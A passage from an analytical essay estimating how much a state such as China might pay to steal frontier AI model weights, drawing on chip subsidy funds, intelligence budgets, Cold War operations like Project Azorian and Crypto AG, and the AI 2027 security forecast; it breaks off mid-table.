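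Unreleased models are the hardest to value from training costs. When Lohn testified in April 2026, outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. He pointed out that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. A government that feared a rival's new model might pay for that knowledge alone, even if it never planned to use the model. Lohn adds that stealing AI technology could help China's own industry and weaken American companies' markets and influence. Harming a rival in this way might be worth a great deal to a state, and that value is unrelated to what the model cost to train.

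## Comparisons with chip and AI subsidies

Training costs show roughly what a thief would save by not building a model. Government subsidies are evidence of how much a state will pay to catch up in AI by any means, and they are far larger. In May 2024, China registered a single chip industry fund with capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. By comparison, even the $1 billion at the top of RAND's scale looks affordable.

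### The inference

The argument from subsidies to theft has four steps:

1. A state spends tens of billions of dollars to close its gap with the leading country in chips and AI.
2. A government that spends this much presumably thinks that closing the gap is worth at least as much.
3. A stolen frontier model would close part of the same gap.
4. The state should therefore be willing to pay a corresponding part of the sum for the weights.

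This argument is a reconstruction. Analysts rarely make it explicitly, and those who come close don't give a percentage. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on security at AI companies, does compare theft with chips. It estimates that American companies' algorithmic secrets, the techniques behind their models, would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. It also criticizes the United States for imposing export controls, which cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps triple Chinese labs' computing costs, while letting equally valuable secrets leak. The essay expects China eventually to put "billions of dollars" into spying on AI companies, but it doesn't derive that figure from the comparison with chips, which concerns techniques rather than weights.

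Other sources discuss the two kinds of spending together without estimating how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes three ways China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power: getting more chips (by smuggling, renting or making them), industrial espionage, and distillation. On the defender's side, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief points out that Congress spent $52 billion on the American semiconductor industry, while the government and companies spent almost nothing on protecting that industry's advantage from theft by other states.

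### What governments are spending

The table lists the main programmes. The dollar figures for China use slightly different exchange rates, taken from press reports and analysts. The first chip fund, for example, comes to either $19.5 billion or $21.8 billion.

| Programme | Date | Amount | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's first chip fund | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | Stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers |
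| China's second chip fund | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | More stakes in the chip industry |
| China's third chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Stakes in the chip industry, including AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| China's national AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Stakes in young AI companies, from computing power and data to robots |
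| China's national venture capital fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Regional funds that invest in chips, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology |
| US CHIPS Act | 2022 | $52.7 billion | Grants and tax credits, mainly for making chips in the United States |
| Europe's AI gigafactories | Planned | About €30 billion | Large computing centres |

*China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) reports the sizes of the three chip funds. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) describes the newer funds and notes that the AI fund came days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports.

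Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because part of the AI fund's money comes from the third chip fund. The total would also leave out a great deal of support from local governments and state-owned companies. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes Chinese provinces and cities that offer AI companies vouchers for computing power and subsidies for models. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reports that the state-owned insurer China Life is preparing a $737 million semiconductor fund.

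The American and European programmes show the scale of government spending, but they are poor evidence of what states would spend on theft, since the United States already has most of the frontier companies. American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which is six times the size of China's third chip fund. A government that can't match such spending has more reason to steal model weights.

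### One percent of a chip fund

One percent of the $47.5 billion fund is $475 million. A $1 billion operation would cost about 2 percent of the fund, and a $10 million operation, the ceiling for RAND's fourth tier (OC4), would cost about 0.02 percent. By this comparison, theft seems cheap at any price experts have suggested.

A government could spend the $475 million on chips instead. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that the Chinese company ByteDance was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. At that price, $475 million would pay for at most about 6,800 chips and the facilities around them. A government might well prefer a working copy of the best American model, but it can be fairly sure of getting the chips, whereas the theft might have, for example, a 20 percent chance of success.

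This comparison is sounder than the percentage because it concerns the next $475 million a government spends, whatever the total. The percentage depends entirely on which total the analyst picks:

| Total | Amount | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry's stake in the third chip fund | $8.3 billion | $83 million |
| Third chip fund | $47.5 billion | $475 million |
| All three chip funds | $96 billion | $960 million |
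| Investment that the venture capital fund should attract | $140 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Chinese AI infrastructure plans, adjusted for local prices | $250 billion | $2.5 billion |
| All Chinese government guidance funds | $1.07 trillion | $10.7 billion |

The smallest total counts only the central government's own contribution. China's finance ministry holds 17 percent of the third chip fund, or 60 billion yuan, according to The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). Six big state-owned banks pledged another 114 billion yuan, about a third of the fund, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). All 19 investors are state-owned, so the money is public in a broad sense, but the banks are buying shares in the fund, not spending tax revenue.

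The $140 billion mixes public and private money. The national venture capital fund has 100 billion yuan of its own, and Beijing hopes it will draw a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime. An analyst who bases the estimated theft budget on the trillion yuan instead of the 100 billion gets a figure ten times as high.

The $250 billion figure comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which expresses China's plans in purchasing-power terms, adjusting for lower prices in China. The adjustment makes sense for the salaries an intelligence agency pays at home, but it would overstate what the agency could pay for anything it has to buy abroad in dollars, such as an American employee's cooperation.

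The largest total covers every Chinese government guidance fund, which steer state money into favoured industries. Wang warns that it counts commitments rather than money paid in, and it spans two decades and many industries besides AI. One percent therefore ranges from $83 million to $10.7 billion depending on which total is used, and the choice of 1 percent is itself unexplained.

### What a subsidy buys that a stolen file doesn't

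Much of the Chinese money is an investment. The chip funds take stakes in companies, and a state that sells its stakes at a profit has no net cost. According to Wang, more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses certain targets. If the third chip fund eventually recovers half its money, its net cost will be about $24 billion. One percent of that is about $240 million, and a $1 billion theft would cost more than 4 percent of it. The CHIPS Act consists of grants and tax credits, so it is closer to ordinary spending.

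Stealing model weights doesn't give a government a stake it can sell. The government could sell copies of the weights, but buyers may not pay much, given Banerjee's doubts about resale.

The funds also serve purposes that have little to do with having the best AI model. Chips go into phones, cars and weapons. Lim's examples of the funds' successes are a phone processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and memory chips made by YMTC. The Lowy Institute's *Chips, subsidies, security, and great power competition* says that governments often justify such programmes by national security while supporting mostly civilian industries. Wang writes that local officials want visible growth before their next promotion and often require companies to reinvest in the area. The state is willing to pay for these benefits, but stolen weights would not provide any of them.

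Independence is probably the most important of these purposes. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Xi he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Lohn suggests that one reason for such efforts may be China's fear of relying on technology that another country could cut off in a crisis.

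The developer can't switch off stolen weights, which gives some independence to the thief, who still has to break in again to get the next model. Government guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, according to Wang. If China needed a new model every year to keep up, 1 percent of the third chip fund, spread over 15 years, would provide about $32 million per theft.

The subsidies and the theft may not close the same gap. The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025) describes China's industrial policy as an effort to help its AI companies catch up with American ones. But Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI as capable as people at all tasks. He said they are working on everything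 from chips to applications. A government with that goal could reasonably spend heavily on chips and very little on stealing the most advanced model, particularly if free models are good enough for most of its factories.

The sums may also not reflect a considered judgement. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker backed by the city of Wuhan, shut down in 2021 after three years of investment without commercially producing a single chip. Lim reports that China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the head of the national chip fund in 2022. Wang says that many Chinese data centres stand idle or run at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Beijing may value progress so highly that it tolerates enormous waste, in which case it might overpay for a theft too. But the money may instead have gone where officials and investors profited from it, and then the totals are little evidence of what the progress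 is worth to the state. Wang thinks the system is wasteful but has been remarkably effective at building industries.

### Industrial money and spy money

An intelligence agency can't draw on a chip fund. TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists the third Big Fund's registered business as including managing private equity and venture capital funds, investing in companies and giving business advice. Its shareholders expect it to hold assets. A theft would have to compete for money with the agency's other operations, and different officials would oversee the spending, probably with much less public explanation.

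Given time, though, a national leader can move money between budgets. So the $47.5 billion is better evidence of what China could spend if its leaders decided a model was worth it than of what an agency could spend on a theft next year.

Estimating a state's theft budget from its chip and AI subsidies can be badly wrong. North Korea is too poor to build a chip industry on anything like China's scale, so this method would predict a tiny theft budget. Yet the country's alleged spending on cyber operations runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that can't afford to catch up by investing may be more inclined to steal.

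### When chips make weights more valuable

The inference treats chips and stolen weights as substitutes, two ways to make the same progress. If they are, China's chip subsidies should gradually make theft less attractive, because a state that can train a good model has less need to steal one.

But weights and chips can also be complements, so having more of one makes the other more useful. A thief still needs inference compute, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that running a stolen model as widely as today's leading models are used could cost much more than training it did. A state that owns the chips has already paid much of this cost.

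China's subsidised chips may be well suited to running stolen models. The House Select Committee reports that Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips in data centres abroad, and use domestic chips largely for less demanding inference work. Chips that are too weak or too few to train a frontier model may still be able to run a copy of one. But the committee also cites US officials' estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a small supply compared with American output.

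Subsidies could raise or lower the value of theft. Suppose a state has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a frontier model, and each copy would produce $50,000 more per year than a copy of the state's own best model. Stealing the weights is then worth $500 million a year. If subsidies double the number of chips, the theft is worth $1 billion a year. But the new chips might also help the state's developers train a better model. If that reduced the stolen model's advantage to $20,000 per copy, the theft would be worth $400 million a year, less than before the subsidies.

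The balance probably changes over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, while smuggling chips and stealing American advances to keep its models one or two years behind rather than four or five. The account rests mostly on personal conversations, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government has decided. If it is right, theft could be most valuable partway through those ten years, when China would have enough chips to use a stolen model widely but could not yet train an equally good one.

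### What fraction the comparison supports

Instead of using an arbitrary 1 percent, an analyst could estimate what share of the third chip fund the weights are worth by multiplying four fractions. The first is the share of the fund that the state won't recover, and the second is the share of that money aimed at frontier AI. The third is how much of the AI goal a stolen model would meet without the factories and skills that subsidies pay for. The fourth adjusts for time, because the theft helps only until the state would have had an equally good model anyway.

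| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money not recovered | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Part aimed at frontier AI | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Part of the AI goal that a stolen model meets | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Time gained, out of 15 years | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Share of the fund | 0.01% | 0.33% | 2.7% |
| Value of the weights | $5 million | $160 million | $1.3 billion |

A few of these numbers have some basis, but the rest are guesses. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of the money in Chinese guidance funds went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, although most of those firms were surely not building frontier models. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to trail American ones by six months.

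The results run from $5 million to $1.3 billion. The 1 percent figure falls within that range, but so do nearly all other published estimates. Even the high column doesn't set an upper limit, because a government that spends $47.5 billion on a goal may value it at several times that. The subsidies do rule out the objection that the larger estimates are too high because no government would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on catching up in AI, since China has committed far more than that several times.

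The time gained is the assumption most likely to change soon. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped China from evading chip controls and distilling American models, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Lohn assumes six months, so a lead that long would make a stolen model two to four times as valuable in this calculation. Closing off these cheaper alternatives to stealing weights would therefore also give China a stronger reason to steal them.

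## What states have paid for other intelligence operations

Intelligence budgets and the costs of a few old operations are a closer guide to what governments will pay for a secret than the subsidies they spend on catching up openly. They also provide a test of RAND's two highest spending ceilings, which are $10 million for a leading state's standard operation (OC4) and $1 billion for a top-priority one (OC5).

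### National budgets

RAND cites several figures for the scale of state hacking, including 231 US operations in 2011, North Korea's alleged $400 million to $800 million a year, and at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020.

The $3.7 billion was the amount requested from Congress, not the amount spent. It was part of a $9.6 billion request for cyber activities in fiscal 2020, which included $5.4 billion for protecting the Defense Department's own networks, according to C4ISRNET's *What's in the $9.6B cyber budget request* (2019). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2019) described the $3.7 billion as money for both offensive and defensive operations, so the amount for breaking into foreign networks was smaller. Security Affairs reported that the next year's request was almost the same, with $3.8 billion for operations. That request included $2.2 billion for the 133 teams that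 carry out the military's cyber operations, according to Defense News. This is about $16.5 million per team, so an operation at the OC4 ceiling would cost about as much as one team does in seven months.

A cost of $1 billion would burden some agencies much more than others. Spread evenly over four years, it comes to $250 million a year. *White House ups DoD cyber budget request* (Pomerleau, 2019) reports a fiscal 2019 budget of roughly $610 million for US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, so $250 million would have been about 41 percent of its budget. It would have been only 2.3 percent of the budget of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and had $10.8 billion, according to leaked figures in FAS's *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*.

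An OC5 operation would have cost the NSA about as much in a year as one of its routine programmes. CIO's *Leaked US spying budget reveals investments in 'groundbreaking' cryptanalysis* lists $278 million in fiscal 2013 for a programme to access communications through American companies. Another programme, GENIE, which put foreign computer networks under secret American control, cost $652 million, according to The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013).

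The figure for North Korea is the least reliable of the three because RAND took it from a 2015 BBC story about a defector. If it is right, $250 million a year would be 31 to 63 percent of the country's total spending on cyber operations.

### Three operations with a known price

Three operations provide the best evidence of what governments have actually paid, rather than what their agencies' budgets would allow. They are the CIA's attempt to raise a Soviet submarine in 1974, the purchase of the Swiss cipher company Crypto AG in 1970, and an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption.

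The table converts their prices to 2024 dollars, the year RAND published its ceilings, using the US consumer price index. The index averaged 49.3 in 1974 and 313.7 in 2024, so the multiplier for 1974 prices is about 6.4 (313.7 ÷ 49.3). The multiplier is 8.1 for 1970 and between 1.35 and 1.39 for 2011 to 2013.

| Operation | Price at the time | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, lowest estimate | $250 million | $1.6 billion |
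| Submarine, highest estimate | $800 million | $5.1 billion |
| Crypto AG, purchase price | $5.75 million | $46 million |
| NSA encryption programme, fiscal 2013 | $255 million | $343 million |
| NSA encryption programme, fiscal 2011 to 2013 | $829 million | $1.1 billion |

Adjusting for consumer prices shows what the money would have bought, but not how large a sacrifice it was. The American economy was about 19 times as large in 2024 as in 1974, without adjusting for inflation. The $250 million spent on the submarine operation would be about $4.7 billion as the same share of the 2024 economy.

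### Project Azorian

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine with three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, in more than 16,500 feet of water. The CIA decided to raise it secretly with a specially built ship, using the cover story that the ship belonged to the businessman Howard Hughes and mined the seabed. A working cipher machine from the submarine might have helped American codebreakers read Soviet naval messages, even though the submarine was an old design and the Soviet navy had probably changed its codes as soon as it went missing. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett 2024) quotes a former NSA director who called this possibility "the driving factor". The government also wanted a nuclear warhead and a missile. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the United States Intelligence Board (Colby)*, Colby told the White House in 1974 that the cipher materials would be "a major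 milestone". The declassified text describes the value of each item in similar terms, without giving a dollar value.

The 40 Committee, a group of senior officials who reviewed covert operations, first saw the project as a $28 million research programme. William McAfee, a State Department official who worked with the committee, recalled that it approved the project step by step until the cost reached $300 million to $400 million. "If that price had been set initially," he said in an interview published by ADST (2016), an American diplomatic oral history group, "more questions would have been asked."

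The final cost is still uncertain. Aid (2010), in *Project Azorian*, notes that the CIA removed the cost overruns from its declassified history, and cites later reports of up to $500 million. ADST's introduction gives $800 million. The lowest figure, $250 million, has the best source: the minutes of a 40 Committee meeting in January 1975, where William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, mentioned it. Even that is well above $1 billion in 2024 dollars.

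The operation mostly failed. In August 1974 part of the ship's claw broke during the lift, and about two-thirds of the submarine fell back to the seabed. According to ADST, the CIA recovered two nuclear torpedoes and some sonar equipment, but no missile and apparently no codebooks or cipher machines. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* still counts it among the agency's greatest intelligence coups. Bennett thinks outsiders can't judge, because most of the 128,000 documents the CIA has acknowledged holding remain secret.

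The January 1975 minutes, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, are a rare record of officials arguing about what a secret is worth. They had to decide whether to spend another $25 million to $30 million on a second attempt. Clements said the gain couldn't justify $250 million if the project were new, but most of the money was already spent and they should finish the job. William Hyland, another official at the meeting, said the government wouldn't spend $60 million on the item they were after (censors have blacked out what it was). William Colby, the head of the CIA, replied that the price was only $30 million and he would gladly pay it. Joseph Sisco of the State Department thought the expense was indefensible and the risk of a Soviet reaction had grown. President Ford approved the second attempt in February but cancelled it in June after the press exposed the project.

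If Colby and Hyland were typical, the government would have paid between $30 million and $60 million for what remained, or roughly $190 million to $380 million in 2024 dollars. That is far less than the project had already cost, partly because most of the submarine had been lost and partly because costs had grown as the project went on. Suppose an agency thinks a secret is worth $200 million and expects to get it for $100 million. After spending the $100 million, it learns that it needs another $150 million. It still makes sense to continue, because the secret is worth more than the remaining cost, but the total will be $250 million. A state can therefore spend more on an operation than it would have agreed to at the start.

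Bennett reports that the CIA initially gave the project only a 10 percent chance of success. At those odds, spending the first $28 million made sense only if the prize was worth at least $280 million, and spending $250 million made sense only if it was worth at least $2.5 billion (about $16 billion in 2024 dollars). Officials had presumably become more optimistic by the time they spent most of the money. Even so, the project shows that a government may spend heavily on a risky operation if it values the prize enough.

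### Crypto AG

The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought Crypto AG, a company that sold cipher machines to governments. Owning the company let them control which customers received machines whose messages American and German codebreakers could read.

Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* traces the idea through a long history of smaller proposals and payments. In 1950 the American codebreaker William Friedman proposed a deal that would have paid the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, $700,000, but officials turned it down. The CIA later planned to buy the firm for $2 million, but accountants concluded in 1959 that it was worth less. In 1960 the agency instead paid Hagelin $600,000, plus $75,000 a year, to restrict his sales. In 1967 the French and German services proposed to buy the company. After two years of hesitation, the Americans joined the Germans and insisted on leaving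 France out.

The price was 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, repeats the Washington Post's figure of $5.75 million. The Post's figure fits the 1970 exchange rate of roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar. The $7 million may be the budget, since the partners had agreed in 1969 to contribute $3.5 million each.

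Even this was too much for the BND's operating budget, and its officials did not want to tell politicians about the deal. They asked the engineering company Siemens to put up the money and become half-owner, but Siemens withdrew in December 1969. The German chancellor's intelligence coordinator, who was delighted by the plan, then found the money, which let the BND spend more than its own budget allowed.

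*Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, calls the operation one of the most successful of its kind in the Cold War and says that the company sold its devices to more than sixty countries. The purchase price comes to less than $1 million per country in 2024 dollars, for access that lasted decades. The company also earned money, with sales rising from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*.

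The operation cost more than the purchase price. The NSA designed cipher methods for the company's machines and needed its own expensive equipment to break them. The US government also promised to cover any money Motorola lost developing a new model.

Azorian and the Crypto purchase both aimed to let the United States read other governments' messages, but Azorian cost at least 34 times as much after inflation and produced far less. Although Soviet naval codes were probably more valuable than those of most Crypto customers, the difference arose mainly because the submarine lay three miles under the sea, while Crypto's owner was willing to sell. Prices like these reflect the difficulty of obtaining a secret more than its value.

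### The NSA's encryption programme

In the 1990s the NSA lost a public battle to put a back door into all encryption. From 2000 it spent billions of dollars pursuing the same goal in secret, according to *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* by Ball, Borger and colleagues, which draws on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. One part of the campaign, the SIGINT Enabling Project, worked to make commercial products easier for the agency to exploit, sometimes with the makers' cooperation.

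The NSA's budget pages, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), confirm the commonly cited figure of about $250 million a year. The project spent $298.6 million in fiscal 2011 and received $275.4 million in 2012, and the request for 2013 was $254.9 million. The request went to Congress in the annual intelligence budget, so this was routine, though secret, government funding rather than money set aside by a special decision about one target.

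The project had only 141 civilian staff, so its budget came to $1.8 million per person. The budgets in RAND's top two tiers imply roughly $100,000 to $250,000 per person. Most of the project's money, about $215 million, went to contractors, and less than $20 million went to government pay and benefits. Counting contractors' employees would narrow the gap, but the example shows that headcount can be a very poor predictor of budget when an agency buys much of what it needs from companies.

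By 2006 the campaign had enabled the agency to break into the protected communications of three foreign airlines, one foreign government's nuclear department, and other targets. But Ball and colleagues found that the agency still couldn't break some encryption, and that the agencies feared losing their advantage if targets learned of it. Their report, published in 2013, gave those targets a reason to change their methods.

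A leaked document from 2007 predicted that codebreaking would make or break future superpowers. Yet the 2013 request cut the project's budget by 7 percent. The agency moved $20.8 million from contractors to other priorities and gave up another $10 million to help reduce the government's deficit, while adding smaller sums elsewhere. Officials can believe that a capability decides which countries are powerful and still weigh it against other spending. A state whose leaders call AI decisive would probably make some of the same tradeoffs rather than spend on it without limit.

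### What the prices say about RAND's ceilings

In Azorian, a government spent more than $1 billion, in 2024 dollars, on a single attempt to obtain secrets from an ageing submarine. That precedent makes the budget for OC5, the top of RAND's scale, plausible, but a state could spend more.

The encryption programme cost more than $1 billion over three years, but it served many operations against many targets. Its cost is a better guide to what an agency spends on its standing capabilities, which RAND's budget for a single operation excludes.

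Crypto AG cost more than four times the OC4 ceiling, or more than twice the ceiling for each of the two partners. But it was hardly a standard operation, and there is little evidence on what standard ones cost. At $10 million each, the 231 operations in 2011 would have cost $2.3 billion in total, about three and a half times GENIE's budget. Most therefore probably cost less than $10 million, unless much of the money came from other programmes.

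A theft of model weights may differ from Azorian. Most of that project's cost came from an engineering problem that money could solve, and the CIA could hope to recover some of it by selling the ship, which Colby told the committee might bring $40 million or $50 million. A thief who faces good computer security may have nothing comparable to buy, so the same sum might improve the odds much less.

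### Why the known cases are a poor sample

All three prices became public against the wishes of the agencies involved. Reporters uncovered Azorian in 1975, and Snowden leaked the NSA's budget in 2013. The full story of Crypto AG came out in 2020, fifty years after the sale, when journalists obtained internal CIA and BND documents. According to FAS, such disclosures of intelligence budgets are rare, and an earlier one happened in 1994, when a congressional committee published figures by mistake.

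This selection could bias the prices in either direction. The known cases may be more expensive than usual, because a project that employs thousands of people is harder to keep secret than a small one, and reporters are more interested in a billion-dollar submarine than in a cheap failure. But agencies also guard their most valuable operations most carefully, as RAND's experts suggested, so the known cases may instead be cheaper than usual. Three examples are too few to show which effect is larger.

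An operation's cost can reveal how much an agency values the intelligence, which gives agencies a reason to hide it. When a lawsuit sought Azorian's records, CIA director Stansfield Turner argued in 1978 that publishing the cost would help foreign services work out "the importance the United States attributed to particular collection activities". An outsider has to make the same inference, from spending to value, about model weights.

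All three operations were also American, though one was shared with an ally, so we can't infer from them how China or Russia would value a similar target. The United States had an unusually large intelligence budget, and the officials who approved Azorian were competing with the Soviet Union for an advantage in nuclear war. A poorer state, or one with less at stake, might have stopped at the first $28 million.

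An agency might struggle to price one theft even from its own accounts. GENIE's managers expected it to control at least 85,000 pieces of planted software by the end of the year, according to SecurityWeek. Dividing the $652 million budget by that number gives about $7,700 each, while dividing it by the 231 operations of 2011 gives $2.8 million. Neither figure is the cost of an operation, because many operations shared the same systems. A budget document published by the National Security Archive describes systems that GENIE built to plan and run them, and an accountant could assign almost any share of the cost of those systems to a particular operation. The marginal cost of one more theft might be a few weeks of staff time, but if the agency had built a new system mainly to reach that target, the cost assigned to the theft could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

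## Scenarios in which AI decides the balance of power

The CIA spent more than $1 billion, in 2024 dollars, trying to raise one old Soviet submarine. Some writers on AI think the weights of a frontier model could soon be far more valuable, because the first country with sufficiently advanced AI would gain a lasting military and economic lead. The highest estimates of what a state would spend to steal weights come from this argument.

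### From a lead in AI to an open-ended budget

In one scenario, a model that can replace human AI researchers speeds up work on its successor, which is even better at research. This could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves much faster than people could have improved it. The explosion might end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a companion essay to *Lock Down the Labs* in Situational Awareness, suggests that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year once machines do all the labour, and that within a few years armed forces without superintelligence would stand no chance against those that had it. Growth forecasts for more ordinary AI are much lower. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will add 0.5 percent a year to global output.

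If the essay is right, a country that falls behind may never catch up. *Lock Down the Labs* therefore predicts that AI will become every intelligence agency's top priority, and that the agencies will "pay any cost" to get into AI companies. The worst case *Situational Awareness* considers is the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Even a country that had been far behind could then start its own intelligence explosion.

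A calculation shows how the figures become so large. Suppose a government thinks that falling behind would cost its $20 trillion economy 1 percent of output a year for ten years, or $2 trillion in all. A theft with a one in a thousand chance of preventing that loss would be worth $2 billion, and one with a one in a million chance would be worth $2 million. The argument can justify almost any sum, because nobody has good evidence for either the size of the loss or the chance of preventing it.

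The 2024 essay Situational Awareness concedes that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced of AI's importance, and that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them. It suggests that China might spend billions of dollars once its leaders are convinced.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Dean, a co-author, wrote the *Security Forecast* to justify the story's assumptions about theft and sabotage.

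Dean keeps RAND's five tiers of attacker and their budgets but changes the test for the defender. To reach a given level, a company must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. In RAND's tiers, an OC4 operation can last a year and an OC5 operation several years, so a company could pass Dean's test and still lose its weights to a slower theft. The two-month window makes sense in a story where models become outdated within months.

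Dean adds a separate scale for research secrets. A company fails on this scale if an attacker obtains a tenth of its ten most important kilobytes of insights from the past month, which is less than a page of text. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe might have been enough to get important secrets from an American AI company in early 2025. Weights are much harder to steal because the file is so large.

The table shows the level of protection that Dean expects each company's weights to have.

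| Company | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The forecast for December 2026 looks fairly accurate, or slightly generous. The security assessments that the Financial Times described that month placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level.

Dean doesn't give a budget for China's theft of OpenBrain's weights in early 2027, when they are protected at the third security level. Defences at that level are not meant to stop an OC4 operation, which costs up to $10 million. So although China would be willing to pay an enormous sum in a scenario where AI decides which country dominates the world, the theft might cost less than a quarter of what the CIA and the BND paid for Crypto AG, after inflation.

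The $10 million would leave out years of earlier work. Dean assumes about 0.5 percent of the OpenBrain employees with access to its best secrets were passing them to China in 2024, a rate roughly consistent with the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. The share rises to 1 percent by December 2026, or 20 people out of 2,000. Recruiting these spies would be expensive, but once in place, they would lower the marginal cost of a theft.

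Some of the forecast rests on polls at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. In January 2025, a group of about ten people estimated a 51 percent chance that at least one of 200 top researchers on an American government project would be a foreign spy or a coerced person, and a 32 percent chance for a Chinese project.

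These groups were small, and people who attend such workshops probably take the threat more seriously than most. Dean also adjusted some of the results to fit the scenario. Participants gave a leading American data centre about a 42 percent chance of reaching SL5 before 2028, and Dean raised that figure because the scenario assumes faster progress and more government help. None of the published questions covered what a theft would cost or what a state would pay.

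### One theft and no second

In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and improve its security. They could steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

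A state in this position has to weigh the value of acting now against the later opportunity it would lose. Suppose Agent-1 is worth $1 billion to it and the next model $3 billion, and it has an 80 percent chance of stealing Agent-1. Acting now is worth $800 million on average, so the state should wait if its chance of stealing the next model is above 27 percent. A state that has not yet stolen anything may therefore be saving its best opportunity for a more valuable model.

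In AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of algorithmic research at OpenBrain, the US company that built it. OpenBrain detects the theft, the US president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Such retaliation offsets some of what China gains from the theft.

Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails because it started too late. It regularly steals research secrets from American companies but can make little use of them without a major AI project of its own.

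In the scenario, China never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4. A member of the scenario team later said in an online discussion that this had been a toss-up. OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so another theft would not have gained it enough to justify the higher cost.

According to a footnote in the scenario, a theft like the first would now take more than three months. China could still afford to attempt a $1 billion OC5 operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would see it coming. Even in this scenario, written by people who expect AI to transform the balance of power, China doesn't attempt the operation.

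A reviewer of a draft thought a second theft was more likely than not, because models were turning out smaller than the scenario assumed and so easier to steal. The reviewer still found a single theft plausible, partly because AI advances so fast in the scenario that there is time for only a few months-long operations.

### Why the size of the gap matters

The team member's explanation implies that a state's willingness to pay depends on how far behind it is as well as on how powerful the model is. If a state's own developers would need *g* months to match the model, and copying the weights and getting them running would take *d* months, the theft gains the state *g − d* months. For example, a state that is two months behind gains no time if copying the weights and getting them running takes three months.

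The table shows the most a state should pay for a theft that takes two months and is certain to succeed, using two invented values for a month gained.

| Value of a month | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 18 months behind |
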